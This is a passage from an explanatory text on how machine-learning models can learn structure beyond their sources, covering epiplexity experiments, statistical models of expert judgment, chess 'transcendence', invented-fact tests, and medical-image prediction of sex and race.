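A case with h = 2 is small enough to do by hand. Take five cells with the ends joined, so that the first and last cells are neighbours, and run the rule for one step. The model sees that the last three cells of the starting row are 010. The first two could be anything, which leaves four candidates:

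| Erased cells | Full starting row | Row after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00010 | 00111 |
| 01 | 01010 | 11011 |
| 10 | 10010 | 11110 |
| 11 | 11010 | 10010 |

Suppose the program actually started from 10010, so the final row is 11110. The model predicts it one cell at a time:

- Three of the four candidates put a 1 in the first cell, so the best prediction is a 75% chance of 1. The cell is 1, which costs 0.42 bits and rules out 00.
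- Two of the remaining three put a 1 in the second cell. The cell is 1, which costs 0.58 bits and rules out 11.
- The last two candidates disagree about the third cell, so the best prediction is 50%. The cell is 1, which costs 1 bit and rules out 01.
- Only one candidate is left, so the fourth and fifth cells are certain and cost nothing.

The total is 2 bits, as it would be for any of the other three rows, because each has a probability of one in four. If the final row had begun with 0, for example, the first cell would have accounted for both bits and the later cells for none.

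The generating program looks up eight answers and erases two cells, without listing candidates or ruling any out. But a model that reaches a loss of 2 bits must be doing something equivalent to elimination.

In the experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, using rows of 32 cells, four steps of Rule 30, and zero to five erased cells. In each case the loss settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum. There are about 4.3 billion possible starting rows, and a training run used roughly 31 million examples, so a model couldn't have done this by memorising whole rows.

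The computation needed to reach the minimum grew exponentially with h. This would be expected if the model checks each candidate and discards those that don't fit, because each erased cell doubles the number of candidates, from 4 for two cells to 32 for five. Finzi and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with this strategy. They didn't look for it inside the models, so the experiment shows that the models predict unfamiliar cases correctly but doesn't establish how.

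A defender of the original argument could reply that the model has still learned only Q, because the probabilities it gives follow entirely from the generating program and the elimination is just a way of calculating them. That is true, and it is why the data processing inequality still holds. But a defender who says this accepts that a model can learn a procedure its source never used, so the argument's conclusion is false if "in the data" means that the sources followed the rule.

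### Filling in a missing table

Brute-force elimination is impractical for more than a few erased cells. In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues used a problem that takes less computation to work backwards. A Markov chain produces a sequence of symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The generating program created a random table of these probabilities for eight symbols, used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols, and then deleted the part of the table that covered h of the eight. The model received the incomplete table followed by the sequence.

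The model can look up the probabilities when the table has an entry for them, but otherwise it has to estimate them from the sequence so far. If the entry for B is missing and C has usually followed B, the model should expect C the next time B appears. The program that generated the sequence had the full table, so it never estimated anything.

When some entries were present and others missing, the models' final loss matched the lowest achievable by looking up the present entries and estimating the missing ones. The models learned to look up entries first and to estimate missing ones later. This is probably the more important of the two results for natural data, because a reader usually has to infer things the writer knew, such as who is speaking or what they want.

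Finzi and colleagues argue that this effect will arise in any model trained to give probabilities to its data, even one that doesn't read from left to right, because judging how probable a finished text is can be much harder than producing one. For example, a writer who knows the murderer can write a murder mystery from start to finish, but judging the text's probability requires considering every murderer the clues would fit.

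### Measuring what a limited observer can learn

To measure how much structure a model takes from its data, Finzi and colleagues introduce a quantity they call epiplexity. They consider every program that gives probabilities to the data X and runs within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes this sum smallest:

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected loss. A longer program is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than it adds in length. For the best program, |P| is the epiplexity of the data and the remaining loss is its time-bounded entropy. The first measures structure that an observer with that much time can learn, and the second measures what still looks random to that observer.

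A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats every sequence as equally likely predicts them as well as any other. An endless repetition of 01 also has almost none, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Epiplexity is high when a long program saves more bits in encoding the data than its extra length adds.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level, which is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time. They admit this isn't rigorous. In a slower method, they train a student model on samples from a teacher model and count the bits needed to pass on what the student learns. This usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

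Epiplexity differs from older measures of information because it limits the observer's computing time. Computers produce "random" numbers by running a fixed program on a short string called a seed. If a 128-bit seed yields a million bits, then by classical information theory, they contain at most 128 bits of information. But if the program is cryptographically secure, no observer with realistic computing power can distinguish the output from a million coin flips. For such an observer, deterministic processing has created almost a million bits of information. The proof assumes that such secure programs exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

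Those bits are all noise, but someone interested in rules wants structure. Finzi and colleagues compared three cellular automata by having models predict a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, and the models learned it almost at once. They made no progress on Rule 30, although its definition is no longer than those of the other two and they had predicted it perfectly over four steps. With Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased, and the epiplexity was much higher than for the other two. The Rule 30 result shows that a rule can be fully implied by the data and still be out of a model's reach.

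Epiplexity was also higher in the experiments where the model had to fill in missing information. In the Markov chain experiment, it was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was, because the model needed both methods only in that case.

How much a model can learn from data also depends on what it already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that a simulator of financial crises can teach a model a good deal about them because the model sees only the simulated prices. The paper adds that the epiplexity of those prices can collapse if the model is also given the simulator's code.

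### Rules that appear only from a distance

Progress on Rule 54 is slow because of the small patterns it produces, called gliders, and this matters for the original argument. Gliders move along the row at a steady speed and change in regular ways when they collide, but they don't appear in the eight answers that define the rule. Someone with enough time can ignore them and run the rule step by step, while someone short of time can predict the final row better by spotting the gliders at the start and working out where they will end up.

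Finzi and colleagues tested this by training two types of model to predict a row 64 steps ahead. One predicted the final row directly, while the other predicted 16 rows, four steps apart, ending with the final one. The direct model did better when computing power was low, and its epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a certain point, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that this model had learned the short solution of running the rule itself, and that the direct model could not do this and had instead been accumulating rules about gliders and their collisions.

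If they are right, a model can learn more rules because it has less computing power. But they infer the gliders from the size of what the models learned, and didn't find them inside the models. They also regard the drop as unusual. For natural data, they expect more computing power to reveal more structure, because a model would need an impossible amount of computation to find a similar short solution, such as simulating the physics that produced the data.

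They have a similar result for the Lorenz system, three equations whose behaviour is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start soon grow large. They trained a model to predict the system so far ahead that knowing the starting point no longer helped. The model couldn't predict individual outcomes, but it learned roughly how often the system visits each region, which gives a butterfly shape. The equations imply that shape, but people found it only by running them on computers.

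In all these cases the extra rules follow from the process that generated the data. The model didn't invent them, but it didn't copy them from the process either. The phrase "in the data" doesn't distinguish between rules that follow from the process and rules copied from it.

### What the reply leaves standing

Finzi and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more broadly than their evidence allows. Their experiments use small models and artificial data, and the general version is a conjecture. They write that it "seems likely" that there is no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length. They prove only that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which they describe as a very modest amount. They also haven't proved that the Game of Life,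 a two-dimensional cellular automaton, meets their definition of emergence.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on new tasks either. Finzi and colleagues trained models on online chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which follows mechanically from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. Under classical information theory, both formats contain the same total information, but putting the position first led to a higher loss and higher epiplexity. After some further training, the position-first model was no better than the other at solving chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

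Finzi and colleagues also found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, and least in small images, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. This may help explain why training on text carries over to so many other tasks. In another comparison, a method that favours training text on which the loss is falling fastest selected text with higher epiplexity, and the resulting model did better on later tests. These are correlations, and they say that a model can learn a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to a given task.

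The inequality also still holds, and the Rule 30 experiment shows where it applies. The loss settled at h bits, and further training would not lower it. The generating program chose the erased cells at random, so the visible cells carry no information about them. A model can learn to use each new cell of the final row perfectly, but before any of that row appears, even the best possible model can only guess the erased cells.

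The Mecklenburg data have the same limit. A network can't learn more about who will flee or be arrested again than the photographs and decisions show, however well it learns what judges do.

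## How a model can outperform the people it learned from

Even within that limit, a network trained on the Mecklenburg decisions could be more accurate than the judges. If a judge's decisions are roughly right on average but vary with her mood or the time of day, a model can learn the average and leave out the variation. Psychologists knew by the 1960s that this could happen, even with models that were only weighted sums.

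### Statistical models of experts

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. For each of 861 patients, a psychologist saw eleven scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated the patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a separate formula to each psychologist's ratings:

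predicted rating = constant + w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₁ × score₁₁

Linear regression set each formula's weights to reproduce one psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 86% of the formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they modeled. The average gain was small, from a correlation of .28 to one of .31. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists 79% of the time. The best formula reached a correlation of .43, and the best psychologist reached .39.

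Goldberg attributes this to people applying their own policies inconsistently. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same profile differently on two days, and this random variation can only make her less accurate. The formula keeps her policy (the weight she usually gives each score) and drops the inconsistency. It also drops anything useful she does that a weighted sum can't express, such as worrying about one high score only when another is low.

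An equation that psychologists had worked out in 1964 shows how these two effects balance:

accuracy of the expert = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the expert's formula = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and G measures how closely the psychologist's formula agrees with that sum. Rₛ measures how well her formula predicts her own ratings, so it falls when she is inconsistent. C measures the valid knowledge she has that the weighted sums miss. For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Rₑ .46, Rₛ .77 and C .08. The formula's accuracy is .68 × .46, or about .31. Compared with the formula, the psychologist loses about .072 in accuracy through inconsistency and gains about .046 from her extra knowledge, so she is less accurate by roughly .03.

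Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The average scored .35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical formula, while a formula fitted to the average scored .33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula could correct little more, and it still left out the psychologists' extra knowledge.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), accepted the finding but questioned the explanation. If the formulas succeed because they preserve an expert's policy, her weights ought to do better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested this by choosing weights at random, fixing only whether each score should count for or against. They put all the scores on a common scale first. These are the correlations with the true outcomes:

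| Task | Experts | Experts' formulas | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

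Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights did better in every task. So the formulas owe much of their success to consistency, and to the fact that almost any sensible weighting gives similar answers. The experts mainly contributed by choosing which factors to consider and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to the coded features predicted survival. The doctors could recognise the relevant features, which the formula could not do, but they combined them badly.

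A formula can outperform an expert without capturing her rule. In the task with ellipses, the experimenters set each value by multiplying pairs of features and adding the products. The weighted sums still outperformed the people, even though the values weren't calculated as a weighted sum.

Later reviews confirm that the gain is common but usually modest. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results for 259 tasks from 78 papers (249 tasks in the version published in 2008). People's judgements correlated .55 with the truth on average, and their formulas .64. The formulas' lead was larger when people were inconsistent or inexperienced, and smaller when people had to find or assess the evidence themselves, perhaps because they then noticed things that the formula had no score for. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from published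 statistics and did not test it on new cases, so their figures probably overstate it a little.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013), used 31 studies in which people got no feedback as they worked. They found that the formulas were more accurate than people by .07 on average, but less accurate by .03 in business tasks. After correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, they put the average gain at .23, but this compares a corrected accuracy for the formulas (.62) with an uncorrected one for people (.39). With their corrected figure for people (.45), the gain would be .17.

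### What counts as transcendence

Each of Goldberg's formulas was based on one person's judgments, but a language model learns from many people, so a stricter test is whether it can outperform the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this idea and defined it formally.

Suppose there are k sources, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that source i gives output y for input x. In chess, x would be a position and y a move. Each input goes to a source chosen at random, so the training data follow the average of the sources:

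f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + f₂(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

A reward r(x, y) measures how good output y is for input x, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test inputs. A model f̂, trained only to predict the sources' outputs, transcends them if

R(f̂) > the largest of R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(fₖ)

Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function, so the learner matches f̄, the mixture of its sources, exactly. Under these assumptions, the argument from distribution matching is correct, and the model can't outperform its best source. Its reward is the average of its sources' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that copies their mixture finds it 60% of the time.

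The proof assumes that the model's user draws outputs with exactly the probabilities the model assigns, but users don't have to. Most language models come with a setting called temperature, written τ, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws an output. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, the program comes closer to choosing the most probable output every time.

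Low-temperature sampling leads to transcendence exactly when always choosing the most probable output would score higher than the best source does. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the sources, because the model's probability for each output combines how often each source would choose it.

### One noisy expert and two mistaken ones

Suppose a chess player has ten possible moves, one of which is best. She picks a move at random 40% of the time and otherwise plays the best one. Each move is picked at random 4% of the time, so she plays the best move 64% of the time (60% + 4%) and each of the other nine 4% of the time.

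A model that copies her exactly plays the best move 64% of the time, as she does. At a temperature of 0.5, it does so about 97% of the time, because squaring the probabilities gives 0.41 for the best move and 0.0016 for each of the others. A model that always takes the most probable move is always right. This would hold even if she picked at random 90% of the time, since the best move would have a probability of 0.19 and the others 0.09 each, but the model would need more data to tell the best move from the others. This is a simpler version of Goldberg's result, since the model keeps her policy without her random choices.

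Combining several sources can also correct their errors, even when each source is usually wrong. Suppose two players each choose the best move 40% of the time, but one otherwise grabs a pawn and the other otherwise gives a pointless check. At low temperature, a model trained on either player alone would make that player's mistake every time. A model trained equally on both would give the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 30%, so at low temperature it can choose the best move every time.

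### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained several 50-million-parameter models on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. Each model's training data included only games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The data recorded moves and results as text, split into single characters, with no ratings or statement of the rules. A model could write an illegal move during play, and it lost the game if it failed to produce a legal one in five attempts.

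Each model played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which the researchers had rated through games against other programs on Lichess. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual rating formulas, a player rated 1500 should take more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000. These two models exceeded the maximum rating of their training players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

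To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues then analyzed 100 games the first model played against the lowest level of Stockfish. For each move it played at low temperature, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate how each would affect the chance of winning. Low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but it made little difference in many positions and added more than five points in a few. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

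This fits a common view that weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, each particular blunder is rare, and the sensible move remains the most probable.

However, the model can't literally take a vote, because after about 15 moves most positions have never occurred in any other game, and there are no other players' choices to count. It has to treat different positions as similar and carry moves over from one to another. Zhang and colleagues found that positions with similar winning chances tended to have similar internal states in the model, which suggests that it does something like this. The chess result therefore depends on generalising to unfamiliar positions as well as on removing noise.

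Zhang and colleagues point to the diversity of the third model's data to explain why it fell short. They measured how much players' moves varied in each position that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in the games of players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with added noise, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player with added noise. Stronger players' remaining mistakes may come from gaps in understanding that many of them share.

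That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The positions that occur often enough to measure come mostly from openings and endgames, and a wide spread of moves doesn't show that people's errors are independent. The comparison also involves only three datasets, which differ in skill as well as diversity. Alternatively, about 1500 may be close to the limit for a model of this size that sees only the text of the moves. Training models of several sizes on each dataset would help separate the two explanations.

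Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about passages from Wikipedia. The models scored higher when the temperature was lowered. This shows that low temperature helps outside chess, but it doesn't test transcendence, because nobody knows how well the writers of the models' training text would have scored.

Voting is also less straightforward with text, because an answer can be worded in many ways, whereas a chess move can be written in only one. If a model assigns a probability of 20% to each of three wordings of the right answer and 40% to one wording of a wrong answer, the most probable text is wrong even though the right answer has 60% in total. Some researchers therefore draw many complete answers from a language model and keep the answer that comes up most often, however it is worded.

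### When the sources share a mistake

Go back to the position with ten possible moves, and suppose there are ten players. Each still picks at random 40% of the time, but seven of them believe that a certain pawn is free to take, when taking it loses the queen. Those seven aim for the pawn, and the other three aim for the best move. The mixture is:

| Move | Probability in the training data | Probability when always taking the most probable move |
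|---|---|---|
| Taking the pawn | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.46 | 1 |
| The best move | 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.22 | 0 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.04 | 0 |

The procedure that corrected every random error now makes the players' shared error every time. The misled players do slightly better because they sometimes pick the best move at random. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since it would only reinforce the model's prediction that players take the pawn.

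Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser about a proposal to have computers imitate personnel officers. They expected imitation to correct for the officers' fluctuating standards and individual quirks. But if the officers shared a misconception about some piece of information, and so gave it the wrong weight, the computer would too.

A formula like Goldberg's reproduces a shared bias at about its original strength, but a system that always chooses the most probable decision can make the bias much stronger. Suppose that among defendants with the same charge and record, judges detain 60% of those who look unkempt and 40% of those who look well-groomed. A system that learned these rates and always recommended the more common decision would recommend jail for every unkempt defendant and for no well-groomed one. The gap between the groups would grow from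 20 percentage points in the judges' decisions to 100 in the system's recommendations. The system would remove individual judges' lapses, but it would also remove the disagreement among judges that had kept many unkempt defendants out of jail.

### Specialists who write about what they know

The proof that a model can't outperform its sources by imitation alone assumed that every source is equally likely to answer every question. On most subjects that isn't true; for example, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and distinguishes three ways a model can outperform its sources.

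Denoising, the case covered so far, requires that the sources deal with the same kinds of input and make independent errors. In selection, at least one source knows the answer, and sources must write more often about what they know than about what they don't. In generalization, no source knows the answer, so the model has to work it out by combining what different sources know.

Even without low-temperature sampling, a model can outperform the people it learned from if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test covering both subjects equally, each scores 50%. If each writes equally about both subjects, a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in their combined text also scores 50%. But if each devotes 90% of their writing to their own subject,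 then 90% of the text on either subject comes from the expert, who is right 90% of the time, and 10% comes from the other writer, who is right 10% of the time. The model then scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that selection requires

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

Here r(a) is the reward that source a earns on an input, g(a) is the probability that a wrote about that input, and E is the average over the test inputs. In other words, the source that is better on a question must also be more likely to write about it.

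Selection can also overcome a shared mistake, because it depends on how much text supports a view rather than how many people hold it. A misconception that most people hold has little effect on the model if they rarely write about the subject and specialists write about it constantly. If the people who are wrong also write the most, selection reinforces their mistake.

### A test with invented facts

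Abreu and colleagues tested all three mechanisms on a made-up world, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They had a language model replace every name in a real database of facts with a fictional one. The result had about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Simulated experts each knew some of the facts and wrote short paragraphs about them, and a language model trained on the paragraphs then had to complete the true facts.

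In the denoising test, experts replaced each fact they didn't know with a random falsehood of the right type, such as the wrong country. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right at a temperature of 0. About 20 experts gave the correct answer for any given fact, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the correct answer was usually the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy was close to the experts' own.

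To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert better knowledge of some clusters than others. With enough experts, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as experts kept more strictly to the clusters they knew best. They present selection as the answer to shared misconceptions. However, the experts appear to have received their false beliefs independently, so the test doesn't show how well selection works when thousands of people repeat the same falsehood.

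Both tests show that a model can contain more knowledge than any of its sources. But every correct answer was a fact that some expert had written down in the training text, so the tests measure how well a model sorts true statements from false ones.

### Answering questions that no source could answer

One question in the generalization test asks which award the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis received. Answering it requires knowing who the screenwriter was and which award that person received. Abreu and colleagues chose test questions that each required two facts known to different experts. No single expert could have answered them, and the training text never paired the questions with their answers.

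The model could learn how such questions work from 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that enough of these examples make combining facts simpler than memorising answers. Imagine ten films that share a screenwriter, about whom an expert knows ten further facts. These 20 facts yield 100 two-step questions, because each film can go with each further fact. A model that memorises the answers needs 100 entries, while one that looks up two facts in turn needs only 20, plus a method for combining them. More generally, combining is the simpler solution when

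number of two-step examples ≥ number of single facts + cost of the combining method

A model biased toward the simplest solution will then learn the method, which also works when the two facts come from different experts.

A language model with a billion parameters reached 34% on the test questions, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Its accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Writing the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37%, but rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

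These scores are well above guessing, but lower than the simplicity argument would lead us to expect. There were more two-step examples than single facts, so unless the method for combining facts is very complex, a learner that always chose the simplest solution would have adopted it and answered nearly every question. The model had learned almost all the single facts, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the shortfall. Training evidently favours simple solutions less strongly than the argument requires, or favours solutions that are simple by a different measure.

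The score rose to over 60% when Abreu and colleagues trained the model to write down the intermediate answer first, a technique called chain of thought. The model names the screenwriter and then that person's award. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this turns generalization into selection, because some expert knew the answer to each step. Studies they cite from 2023 and 2024 found that larger models were little better at combining facts without written steps. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, but they suggest why writing out steps helps so much.

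The data imply the screenwriter's award without stating it, and none of the sources could have named it. The experts combined facts only within their own areas, but the model applied the same procedure to pairs of facts when no single expert knew both. It therefore reached new answers using a rule that every expert already followed.

Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors, as their chess models do, gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Abreu and colleagues' three categories leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

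## Patterns that no person was using

In most cases so far, the training examples recorded people's choices, such as the order a writer gave two adjectives or which defendants a judge sent to jail. Even a model that outperformed those people had learned by predicting what they would do. But training targets can also record facts other than people's choices. A patient's file records the patient's sex, and playing a chess game to the end shows whether a program's moves were good. With targets like these, a model can learn a rule that nobody was following, even unknowingly.

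A trained model could go beyond human intuition by using a cue too faint for people to perceive. It could also combine many cues, each so weak that a person using one alone would do little better than guess. Or it could search through more possibilities than a person has time for. Research on medical images is mainly relevant to faint and weak cues, and research on games and mathematics is relevant to search.

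### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on about 1.8 million such photographs to predict other facts about the patient, including sex. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, it rated the man's as more likely to be male 97% of the time. This is an AUC of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5 and the mug-shot network scored 0.625. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

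Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos, Liu and colleagues then came close, with an AUC of 0.93 from about a tenth as many photographs. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that their model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source. On those photographs, the model was correct for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, so it probably relied partly on the fovea.

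Men and women in a dataset may also differ in age or health, and a network could use those differences instead of anything specific to sex. Delavari and colleagues therefore studied men and women with diabetic eye disease in 2025, matching them for age, ethnicity, disease severity and long-term blood sugar. Their best network still scored 0.75 with only 2,071 training photographs. Earlier networks trained on a few thousand photographs had scored between 0.60 and 0.73, so the matching did not remove the signal.

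Identifying the signal has been harder. Poplin and colleagues mapped the parts of each photograph that most affected the prediction. The maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of a sample and the blood vessels in 71%, but such maps show only where the cue is. Other researchers measured known features by hand, such as the angles of the vessels and the shape of the disc. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a formula combining these measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults.

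Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, used a network to generate hypotheses. They trained it to predict sex from retinal photographs, looked at which regions it relied on, and listed every difference those regions suggested. They tested the list on 100 new ones and retested the differences that survived on 400 more. The area around the optic disc was slightly darker in men. Men's vessels also had more branches and branching points, a greater total length, and wider coverage of one quarter of the retina.

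All five differences are small. The largest, in the number of branching points, is 0.30 standard deviations. If features are independent and normally distributed, the standard formulas are

combined difference = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

AUC = Φ(combined difference / √2)

Here each d is the gap between the male and female averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A single feature with a difference of 0.30 gives an AUC of about 0.58. Reaching 0.97 would take roughly 80 independent features of that strength. The calculation shows that many features, each nearly useless alone, can together give an almost perfect prediction that nobody could make by eye. It doesn't describe what Poplin's network did, because real features overlap and the network may have found stronger ones.

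Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried the approach that had worked for mug shots, generating images in which changing one attribute also changes the prediction. Making the vessels behind the retina more visible raised the predicted chance that the eye belonged to a man, although earlier research had suggested the reverse. The expert panel that reviewed the images suspected a peculiarity of the dataset, such as a difference in short-sightedness or pigmentation between its men and women. So researchers can name parts of a rule for telling the sexes apart, but no rule they have stated is nearly as accurate as the best network.

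### Recorded race from X-rays

Radiologists have generally believed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. The networks identified Black patients from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on datasets from other hospitals.

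Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether confounders could explain the result. They predicted race from possible confounders alone, and got an AUC of 0.55 from body-mass index, at most 0.61 from the diagnoses, and 0.65 from age, sex, disease and body build together. When they clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, the AUC was still about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine could also still predict race. But a network trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups reached an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the result from diagnoses alone suggests, although balancing a dataset this way usually leaves fewer images to learn from, which could also lower the AUC.

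They also could not trace the cue to any one part of the image. In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. Networks trained on images reduced to fine texture still predicted race when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Even images of 4 by 4 pixels contained some information about race.

Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks weren't relying on proxies for race or on differences in how hospitals took the images. Later work suggests that conclusion was too strong. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) summarise a 2023 finding that a model can predict race from just the number of pixels at each level of brightness, with no anatomy. They also cite a 2024 study that found technical settings to be major contributors,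 including whether the beam passed through the patient from the front or from the back. Staff often use the front-to-back view at the bedside, for patients too ill to stand.

Lang and colleagues found three attributes that affected a model's prediction that a patient was Black. More conspicuous bones made that prediction more likely, while larger upper lungs and a higher collarbone made it less likely. Their panel classed the lungs and the collarbone as likely confounders. A high collarbone is typical of bedside images, and in the training data White patients made up a larger share of bedside images than of other images. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses a model to describe differences between sets of X-rays in words, also points to differences in how hospitals acquire images of White and Asian patients. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks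 predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart across institutions, but that predictions of race were weaker, didn't carry over well to other institutions and seemed to depend on known confounders.

The X-rays do contain a signal of race that no radiologist was using. But at least part of it appears to be a pattern in how hospitals take the images, and other networks have similarly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Training a network to predict race also doesn't show that diagnostic networks use race. When Sutariya and Petersen trained an extra layer to predict race from a diagnostic network's internal state, it reached an AUC of only 0.64.

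### Predictive features that look like noise

A photograph of a dog can be changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network that had classified it correctly now calls it a cat. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that the change adds a real feature of cats that people don't notice but that predicts the label well in ordinary photographs. Most researchers had for years regarded adversarial examples as malfunctions.

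To test this, they altered each training image until a network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset is nonsense, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The new network classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Since the visible content of the training images didn't indicate their labels, the network must have learned from the tiny alterations.

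This account has held up in part. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool a network but that a new network learns nothing useful from, so some adversarial examples are just malfunctions. Ang Li and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that the hidden features lose most of their usefulness for networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. This suggests the features depend heavily on one style of training and are less like general facts about cats.

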